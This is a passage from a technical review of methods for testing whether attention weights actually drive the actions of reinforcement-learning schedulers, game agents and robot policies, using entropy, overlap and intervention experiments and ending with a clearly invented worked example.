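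The gap also ignores the order of the steps. Attention that switches from A to B once, halfway through a run, has the same gap of 0.69 as attention that alternates between them at every step. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) proposes an "attention change rate" to capture these shifts. One simple version is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights from one step to the next, averaged over the run. It is 1 for attention that alternates at every step and about 0.001 for attention that switches once in 1,000 steps.

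Pandev's results are less useful than the idea. The study covers five agents in one video game, has no table of values for the change rate, and describes the same agent's heat maps as narrow in one passage and diffuse in another.

### Situations the policy brings about

A run contains only the situations that the workload and the policy's own actions produce. Annasamy and Sycara showed how much this can conceal in a network that plays Atari games. For each action, the network stores 20 learned vectors, called keys, each with a fixed value between −25 and 25. It compares the current screen with the keys, turns the comparisons into attention weights with softmax, and uses the weighted average of the values as the action's Q-score. The attention is over stored keys rather than objects on the screen, but its weights determine the Q-scores.

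In Ms. Pac-Man, Annasamy and Sycara placed an extra pellet beside a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent kept to its usual moves and left the pellet uneaten. Its attention showed that it was "extremely confident" at first, which they took to suggest that the network hadn't registered the pellet. In Space Invaders, they turned the aliens' triangular formation upside down, and the agent still shot from the far left, as before, and failed to clear them. They designed these tests by hand after studying the agent, so the tests don't show how common such failures are, but averages from ordinary games would not have revealed them.

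A policy affects which situations it faces, and this also complicates comparisons between schedulers. Suppose two schedulers distribute attention by the same rule, but the later parts of one network choose tasks badly. The good scheduler usually faces one urgent task, so its entropy is near 0. The bad one builds up a backlog and usually faces four equally urgent tasks, so its entropy is near 1.39. Low entropy then goes with meeting more deadlines, as Fu and colleagues expect, but only because good scheduling keeps the queue short.

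Testing both schedulers on the same saved queues removes this problem. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025) measure attention in game agents this way, on a fixed set of frames. They also tried generating new frames for each measurement and got similar results. However, a fixed set may include situations that a particular policy would never reach.

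### Steps, seeds and workloads

Successive steps are not independent. If a task needs 50 ticks of processor time, a scheduler may attend to it and pick it 50 times in a row, and the average counts one decision 50 times. Fu and colleagues account for this kind of dependence in their mathematical analysis of training by replacing the number of samples with a smaller effective number. The same correction applies to averages of entropy and overlap.

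If the correlation between two steps shrinks by a constant factor ρ for each step separating them, T steps contain about as much information as T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, a run of 10,000 steps is equivalent to about 50 independent steps. For an overlap of 0.92, treating all 10,000 steps as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.005. Accounting for the correlation raises the margin to about 0.075, more than half the drop from 0.92 to 0.79 in the stress test. Runs with many short, unrelated jobs would have a smaller ρ and a smaller margin.

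A longer run doesn't show how much trained networks differ from one another, as Wiegreffe and Pinter found they can between training runs. Training more networks doesn't replace testing more workloads, either. On 200 randomly generated workloads, Fu and colleagues' scheduler met 87% of deadlines on average, but the results for individual workloads ranged from 7% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Across five training seeds, the average had a standard deviation of only 1.9 points. If entropy and overlap vary in a similar way, a single margin of error that pools seeds and workloads would hide that most of the variation comes from the workloads.

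In one test, Fu and colleagues changed the workload from light to a burst and then to sustained heavy load, with 200 tasks and eight processors. The scheduler met 84.1% of deadlines without further training and 89.2% after 20 episodes of adaptation. They report only the share of deadlines met, but entropy and overlap for each phase, before and after adaptation, would have shown whether either measure changes when the policy improves.

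### Summaries of attention in other agents

Several studies have summarised attention across an agent's behaviour and compared the summary with something else. "Attention" has different meanings in these studies, and some of the networks have no attention weights.

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained 50 agents on each of three versions of the video game Pong. The first was ordinary Pong, the second added a ball that earned no points, and in the third both balls earned points. To measure attention, the researchers used a propagation method like those described earlier to trace the network's output back to the pixels, then added up each object's relevance over 150 frames.

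Agents trained on the first two versions attended most to the only ball that earned points, while those trained on the third slightly favoured the second ball. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some attention. To test whether this attention was reflected in the agents' choices, Beylier and colleagues ran 100 trials in which two balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. The agents' choices matched the balance of their attention, and those trained with the worthless ball sometimes went for it.

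This is a good check because the trials measure behaviour separately from attention. However, each version of the game changes what the agents earn points for, so the reward could shape both the attention and the choice of ball without one causing the other. The researchers also kept only frames in which every object was visible and none overlapped, which may have excluded some of the game's most important moments, when a ball meets the paddle.

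Selder and colleagues extended the method to four learning algorithms on Atari games and to a simulated human arm that presses buttons and steers a toy car. They reproduced their main results with other ways of tracing relevance. In the Pong trials, they swapped the colours of the balls to check that agents weren't choosing by colour alone. In Breakout, they recoloured the bricks and measured how much reward each agent lost. They report that differences in attention correspond to measurable differences in behaviour.

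Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used attention weights directly. They studied robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and plan a sequence of movements, 50 at a time in the main model. For each planned movement, they calculated the entropy of its attention over 968 image and language tokens. Entropy generally rose along the sequence and then levelled off. It rose faster when the robot was about to grasp an object than when the robot was still approaching.

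To test whether entropy is related to plan quality, Xu and colleagues compared planned movements with recorded demonstrations. The correlation between entropy and squared error was 0.19, or 0.21 after they controlled for how far ahead each movement was. Both correlations are weak, but the relationship was far from linear. The quarter of movements with the highest entropy had 10.4 times the average squared error of the rest, and errors rose sharply once entropy reached about 95% of its maximum. The p-values, below 10⁻¹²⁰, are probably too small, since neighbouring movements in a plan are likely to have similar entropies and errors.

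Xu and colleagues then made the robot stop and plan again whenever entropy stayed above that level. This raised average success rates compared with always carrying out a fixed number of movements. So attention entropy can be a useful warning about a particular plan, whether or not the spread of attention causes the errors. An average over the whole run would have hidden both the warning and the difference between approaching and grasping.

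In a 2019 AI Safety Camp project, Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues trained agents to play six Atari games, using an attention layer that restricted which parts of the image could influence the action. They added a penalty to the training objective to lower the layer's entropy. A small penalty concentrated the attention on a few places without noticeably reducing the reward in five of the games. In the sixth, BeamRider, none of the agents had learned to play well by the end of training, with or without the penalty.

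Nikulin and colleagues checked only the attention itself and the agents' reward, not whether the places with the most attention determined the agents' actions. But their result does show that a training choice can lower entropy substantially while the agent plays about as well as before, so a difference in entropy between two policies need not mean that one decides better.

### Grouping situations before describing them

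Bekkemoen and Langseth divide states into groups and describe each group separately instead of averaging over all states. Their method leaves the trained policy unchanged and learns which group each state belongs to and a mask for each group. The mask gives each input feature a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the feature keeps its actual value, at 0 the method replaces it with its value at the start of the game, and numbers in between blend the two. Training pushes the masks as close to zero as possible while keeping the policy's action probabilities nearly unchanged.

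In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the method produced five groups. In one, the policy used the car's velocity but not its position when accelerating left. An average over the whole run could not show this, because the policy used the two features differently in other groups.

Bekkemoen and Langseth tested the masks by letting the policy play with masked inputs. They tested the groups by replacing the policy with a much cruder one that always takes the same action within a group. The table shows average scores over 100 episodes, where higher is better.

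| Task | Original policy | Masked inputs | One action per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −114 | −113 | −133 |
| Cart Pole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −73 | −72 | −96 |
| Flappy Bird | 480 | 492 | 458 |
| Swimmer | 306 | 306 | 338 |

Masking made almost no difference, which is what the method trained the masks to achieve. The last column is more impressive, because nothing in the training required each group to have a single action. In Flappy Bird, where mistiming one flap can end the game, the crude policy came close to the original with only 11 groups. With groups formed from the raw states or from the scores of other explanation methods, it reached only 2.1.

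A mask value of zero means that the policy would act in nearly the same way if the feature had its starting value, which can happen even if the policy uses the feature. The researchers chose the number of groups by inspecting several attempts. Their largest task with a clear set of features, Flappy Bird, had only 12 features. A queue of 600 tasks would first need to be summarized, for example by the total workload and the number of urgent tasks.

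A global explanation can also fail this kind of test. Annasamy and Sycara turned their network's stored keys back into images to show what kind of screen leads the network to favour each action. They then chose actions by comparing the current screen with those images. In Ms. Pac-Man, these choices matched the agent's in at most 31% of steps, compared with 11% for random choices among nine actions. The chance-corrected agreement is about 0.22, so the images capture only a small part of what the network does.

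### Global descriptions without attention

A whole policy can also be described without attention. Fu and colleagues describe their scheduler with a priority rule that combines slack with remaining work and imitates the scheduler's choices. Jabbari and colleagues measure the mutual information between each input feature and the action. They sort each measurement into categories, such as "high, but forecast to drop", and count how often each category occurs with each action. They then apply the formula given earlier, with the feature in place of the step and the action in place of the attended token.

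Mutual information between an input and the action can detect influences that both attention measures miss. The earlier policy with uniform attention picked task B under a light workload and task A under a heavy one. If the two workloads are equally common, the mutual information between workload and action is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the highest possible value for two equally common actions.

Jabbari and colleagues used the method to diagnose a policy that chooses the quality of streamed video. The policy received eight bandwidth values, covering three past steps, the present and four forecast steps. It also received eight values for throughput, the rate at which data had actually arrived, covering seven past steps and the present. Among the bandwidth values, those one and two steps ahead had the most mutual information with the action. Among the throughput values, the one from two steps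 in the past had the most, whereas a policy without forecasts relied on more recent values. They concluded that the policy had learned which positions in the bandwidth list were useful and wrongly applied the same pattern to the throughput list.

They redesigned the inputs so that all the related lists covered the same period. The redesigned policy's average bitrate was 9.0% higher than that of the policy without forecasts, whereas the original forecasting policy's was only 1.8% higher. The diagnosis may well be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the redesigned policy also received forecasts of throughput and delay, which the original lacked, and its forecasts came from a different model.

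Mutual information shares some weaknesses with the attention measures. It depends on which situations the run contains. If heavy load occurs in only 5% of steps in the two-load example, the mutual information falls from 0.69 to 0.20, although the policy hasn't changed. Measuring it one feature at a time can also miss the effect of combinations. Suppose a policy runs task A when exactly one of two sensors is active, and task B otherwise. If each sensor is independently active half the time, neither sensor alone has any mutual information with the action, even though the two together determine it.

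Mutual information also can't separate policies that make the same choices for different reasons. For example, if engineers always number tasks in order of slack, it can't distinguish the earlier network that uses slack from the one that uses identifiers.

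## Testing whether attention drives a policy's actions

A scheduler may attend to the task it picks because attention influenced the choice, or because urgency influenced both. Observing more decisions doesn't separate these cases, since urgency, attention and choice still vary together. An engineer can separate them by changing the attention while keeping the queue the same. If the scheduler then picks a different task, urgency can't explain the change.

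Engineers can intervene at four points, and each answers a different question.

| What the engineer changes | What stays the same | What a different result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The input, such as one task's slack | The trained network | The policy uses that part of the input, through attention or some other route |
| The attention weights | The input and the value vectors | It matters which tokens get the weight |
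| A head's output | The input and the other heads | The policy uses something the head supplies |
| The training, for example with uniform weights | The task and the rest of the design | Learned attention helps with the task |

The earlier scheduler that used uniform attention to average the workload shows why attention weights and output need separate tests. Shuffling the attention weights changes nothing, because they are all equal. Removing the head's output changes the scheduler's choice under one of the two loads, because the network no longer receives information about how much work is waiting.

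### Changing the situation

Researchers have often used heat maps to explain agents' behaviour without intervening to test the explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of those came with a further experiment. One of these experiments was Annasamy and Sycara's test with an added object. None of the nine claims based on attention maps came with a further experiment.

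Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by altering the state of the game. Their agents had no attention layer, so they used saliency methods to produce the maps. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when the researchers moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right.

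In Amidar, a maze game, an enemy's distance from the player correlated only weakly with its highlighting in the maps, although nearby enemies had seemed to stand out. The correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 over 1,000 frames, and from −0.06 to 0.04 when the researchers moved the enemies.

The maps also highlighted Amidar's displayed score. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, randomised it, reset it repeatedly or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed. The agent evidently used the score, so the maps marked something relevant, but they didn't show which changes would reduce the reward most.

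Such tests are easier on a scheduler, whose input is a list of numbers, but the numbers depend on each other. Raising a task's remaining work by 2 also lowers its slack by 2. Testing remaining work alone therefore requires moving the deadline 2 units later as well. Even then, a changed action doesn't show that attention was responsible, because a task's own information also reaches its Q-score through the residual connection.

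### Blocking attention inside agents

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) combined attention maps with interventions on VPT, a 250-million-parameter agent that plays Minecraft. The agent can attend to only the last 128 frames, about six seconds of play, yet it carries out tasks that last several minutes. Its attention heads mostly attended to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, such as a frame in which it had just destroyed a block. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the older frames help the agent keep its place in the task, but they call this speculative.

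For the intervention, they recorded 300 frames in which the agent attacked a villager standing under leaves, apparently mistaking him for a tree, and then turned to some real logs. At each frame, they set one number in one head's output to zero, recalculated the action probabilities and restored the number. They repeated this for all 128 numbers in each of the 64 heads, which took 8,192 trials per frame. Zeroing a single number had a meaningful effect only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack, and not when the probability of attacking was near 0% or 100%.

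This doesn't show that attention is irrelevant to confident decisions, because each trial removed only a tiny part of the network's information. When Jucys and colleagues erased the agent's memory at every step, so that it had no earlier frames to attend to, it barely chopped one log. They also cite earlier work by Joseph and colleagues, who replaced the output of the most influential first-layer head with its average. This shifted the agent's preference for attacking but did not affect how well it completed its task, so changed preferences, changed actions and worse performance are separate results.

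In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked much larger parts of attention in two robot policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, which both receive camera images and a written instruction. They added a very large negative number to selected attention scores before the softmax, which sets those weights to zero and redistributes the weight among the remaining tokens. The table shows how often simulated robots completed their tasks when the tokens that produce the actions could not attend to the text or to the images. Each figure covers 200 attempts.

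| Policy | Attention blocked | Long tasks | Goal tasks | Spatial tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | To text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | To images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | To text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | To images | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

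Blocking attention sometimes does little damage. OpenVLA lost 0.4 percentage points when the researchers blocked only a newline token. π0.5 lost 1.3 points when they blocked only the words of the instruction, but an average of 13.8 when they blocked all of its text. This suggests that much of the larger loss came from blocking formatting tokens, such as the marker that starts the text, rather than the instruction. Such markers often serve as attention sinks.

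The study also measured where attention fell during the long tasks. OpenVLA's most attended image patch was on the robot or a relevant object in 96% of cases, compared with 63% for π0.5. Even so, OpenVLA seemed to rely less on image attention. Without it, OpenVLA still completed 16% to 44% of the attempts outside the long tasks, while π0.5 almost never succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because both policies failed nearly every time on the long tasks, where attention was measured.

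A policy's actions can also change while its attention stays much the same. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blended each late layer's update to the vectors that produce π0.5's actions with the updates from earlier layers. Average success on a set of robot tasks rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Almost all of the gain came from one of five groups of tasks, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. The attention maps looked similar before and after, and the share of attention on the relevant object barely moved, so statistics based on attention would not have revealed the change in actions.

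### Attention as a bottleneck

Designers can instead build a policy so that information has to pass through attention. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) does this for agents that play Atari games. A vision network turns the screen into a 27 by 20 grid of vectors. Four attention heads each take a weighted sum over the grid, and the rest of the agent receives only these sums, with no residual connection bypassing attention.

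This ensures that the current screen can affect the action only through the attention layer. But the agent also has a memory and receives its previous action and reward, so the current screen may not determine the action. In principle, the agent could follow a memorised sequence of moves while its attention followed the enemies. A large weight on one part of the grid also doesn't mean that the information came from that part of the screen, because the vision network mixes neighbouring positions and retains information from earlier frames. And if many positions hold similar vectors, moving the weight between them makes little difference, as Jain and Wallace found in text classifiers with the same kind of bottleneck.

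In one of several tests, Mott and colleagues drew an extra fish onto the screen in Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only as pixels, so it survived, and the agent turned back and fired again. In this design, the information about the fish must have come through the attention layer, although one example can't show how reliably that happens. In an ordinary transformer, the same behaviour would show only that the agent had noticed the fish.

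They also set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero while the agents played. Scores in four games were 88% to 116% of the originals, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. The agents therefore seem to get most of what they need from the strongly attended positions, but the uncertainties are large enough that a moderate drop in scores is still possible.

Finally, Mott and colleagues retrained agents whose heads used the same learned queries at every step, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Attention could still vary with the screen. The median score over seven games, where 100% is human level, fell from 541% to 275%. They report significant drops in six games, but the final scores in Enduro were tied. In Seaquest, the agent with fixed queries scored 1,436%, compared with 28% for the original design. The original design had scored 547% in the paper's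 main results, so part of that gap may come from differences between training runs.

### Tracing why a head attends

Blocking a head's attention can show that it matters without showing what it looks for. Kamath and colleagues address this by breaking attention scores into parts. They first describe each token's vector as a sum of features, which are learned directions that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Because a score comes from multiplying a query by a key, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

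score = Σ x(i) y(j) w(i, j), summed over all pairs of features i and j.

Here x(i) is the strength of feature i in the attending token, y(j) is the strength of feature j in the token it attends to, and w(i, j) depends on the head's query and key matrices. The full sum also has terms for a constant and for whatever the features don't capture. A separate calculation estimates how much each head contributes to the link between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next.

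The researchers used interventions to check their explanations. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes". The researchers found some heads that respond when a property fits an object and others that respond when it doesn't. They weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, only in these heads' queries. Attention shifted from the first group of heads to the second, and the answer changed to "No". This is stronger evidence than a heat map because the researchers predicted which change would alter both the attention and the answer.

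The method explains attention scores better than attention weights, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of all competing tokens, and finding the ones that matter still requires manual inspection. The features also leave part of each vector unexplained, and in one example this hid how the model had worked out that an answer was correct. Other heads can also compensate for the altered ones. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers had to alter 3% to 10% of the heads to change the prediction, but fewer than half as many when they held the attention of the other heads fixed.

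An explanation that fits a few examples may also fail elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Individual examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The same head also links the parts of long words and connects line breaks, so a study of any one task would have described it incompletely.

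*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* present other methods for finding the features that direct attention. All of this work concerns language models. The first layer of Fu and colleagues' scheduler would be easier to trace. If its tokens encode only slack, there are 128 possible task tokens and one idle token, so each head has 16,641 possible attention scores. An engineer could calculate all of them and see which levels of slack each head scores highest.

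### A hypothetical test for a scheduler

This example uses invented designs and numbers. Suppose engineers compare two scheduler designs, X and Y, each running one processor. In design X, a task's token contains only its own slack and remaining work, so the network needs attention to compare tasks. In design Y, each token also contains the total workload and the slack of the most urgent rival. An extra training objective directs Y's attention to urgent tasks, whether or not the network uses that attention to choose actions.

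The engineers train each design five times from different random starting values. They save 9,000 queues from quiet periods and 1,000 from bursts, each with at least 20 waiting tasks, and give every network the same queues. They then take these steps:

1. Record attention entropy and attention–action overlap with the networks unchanged.
2. Shuffle the attention weights in every row of every head, and count how often the chosen task changes.
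3. Restore the weights, set the output of every head in both layers to zero, and count again.
4. Run the schedulers with each change in place, and count missed deadlines.
5. Train five new networks of each design with uniform attention weights, and count their missed deadlines.

Shuffling the attention weights preserves their entropy, so it tests only where the weight falls. Random weights would also change how concentrated the weight is. In *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, Rašajski and colleagues (2026) use random weights in a network that analyses faces. They measure attention's effect as the output with the learned weights minus the output with random ones. With 600 tasks, such random weights would have an entropy of about 5.9, compared with the 0.14 that Fu and colleagues report under normal load.

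The long queues also matter because a shuffle leaves the largest attention weight in place with probability 1/N, where N is the number of tasks. That probability is at most 5% with 20 or more tasks, but a third with three.

| Invented result, averaged over five networks | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attention–action overlap | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean attention entropy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Actions changed by shuffling, quiet periods | 12% | 1% |
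| Actions changed by shuffling, bursts | 58% | 2% |
| Actions changed by removing the output, quiet periods | 15% | 1% |
| Actions changed by removing the output, bursts | 64% | 3% |
| Deadlines missed in bursts, network unchanged | 25% | 25% |
| Deadlines missed in bursts, weights shuffled | 49% | 26% |
| Deadlines missed in bursts, output removed | 53% | 26% |
| Deadlines missed in bursts, retrained with uniform weights | 38% | 25% |

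Every intervention distinguishes the two designs, although entropy and overlap do not. Design X's actions depend on attention, especially in bursts, while design Y's hardly do. If the engineers pooled all 10,000 queues, they would find that shuffling changed 17% of X's actions, which would hide most of the effect in bursts. They should also report the range over the five networks. If shuffling changed between 51% and 66% of X's actions in bursts and between 1% and 4% of Y's, chance differences between training runs would be unlikely to explain the gap.

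Missed deadlines should be counted separately from changed actions because some changes are harmless, such as swapping two equally urgent tasks. Other changes start a backlog that causes several missed deadlines later, and saved queues can't show those later misses.

Retraining shows what the task requires, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with uniform weights. Design X retrained without attention misses 38% of deadlines in bursts, so it can still do some of what the original network does. If removing the attention output had changed many actions while shuffling the weights changed few, the network would probably be using attention to average over tasks, and how the weight was distributed among them would matter little.

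If the overlap comes from token 0's final-layer row, as in Fu and colleagues' main definition, the engineers should also shuffle that row alone. When each task's Q-score comes from its own token, this shuffle can affect only the score for idling, and it might change 1% of X's actions. The overlap would then describe weights that don't drive X's choices, even though other attention weights do.

### The problem of unfamiliar states

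The main objection to such tests is that they put the network into states that did not occur in training, where the later layers may fail for reasons unrelated to how they normally select actions. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's altered weights.

In the robot experiments, when Shi, Ren and colleagues stopped π0.5's image and text tokens from attending to each other, success on the long tasks fell from 93.5% to 0%. When they also stopped the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%. Removing a second source of information could not have helped if lost information had been the whole problem, so the drop to 0% does not show that the policy must combine images with text. More likely, the text tokens had ended up with unusual vectors that misled the rest of the network. Adding the second block did not help on the other three groups of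 tasks, so this explanation may not cover every failure.

Removing an attention output can also have side effects. Fu and colleagues' scheduler standardises the size of each token's vector after adding the attention output, so removing that output gives the token's own information more influence than usual. Replacing the output with its average over many queues would be a milder change. Jucys and colleagues noticed little difference between removing and averaging in the Minecraft agent, but they altered only one number at a time.

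The objection applies mainly to large effects, as it did to Jain and Wallace's shuffling, but small effects can mislead too. The best Q-score may be so far ahead of the others that only a very large change would reverse the choice, so the engineers should report close decisions separately from clear ones. Backup heads could also hide the effect of removing one head, which is why the hypothetical test removes them all.

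Retraining avoids unfamiliar states, because the new network adapts to its altered attention, but it produces a different policy.

A comparison with random changes uses the original policy. For each shuffle, the engineers measure how far each head's output moved, then move the original output the same distance in a random direction. If random changes altered 55% of design X's actions in bursts, the 58% altered by shuffling would mostly reflect X's sensitivity to any change of that size. If they altered 14%, the placement of the weights would matter in its own right. Zhao and colleagues used a similar control on images and found that hiding the relevant object changed the policy's late vectors 1.8 times as much as hiding an equal area elsewhere. Random directions may be too easy a comparison because later layers may ignore most of them. Using the differences between outputs from real queues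 as directions would be a stricter control.

Engineers can also replace the attention weights with ones the network produced for a different input. Suppose Brakes has a slack of 1 and Radar a slack of 4, and the scheduler attends to Brakes and runs it. In a second queue, which differs only in that Brakes has a slack of 9, the scheduler attends to Radar and runs it. The engineers then rerun the first queue with the attention weights from the second. If the scheduler now runs Radar, the weights were enough to change its choice, even though Brakes was still more urgent. If it still runs Brakes, the choice depends more on information that the weights don't control. The network has never processed this exact combination of vectors and weights, but both come from ordinary queues, so the result is harder to dismiss than one from shuffled weights.
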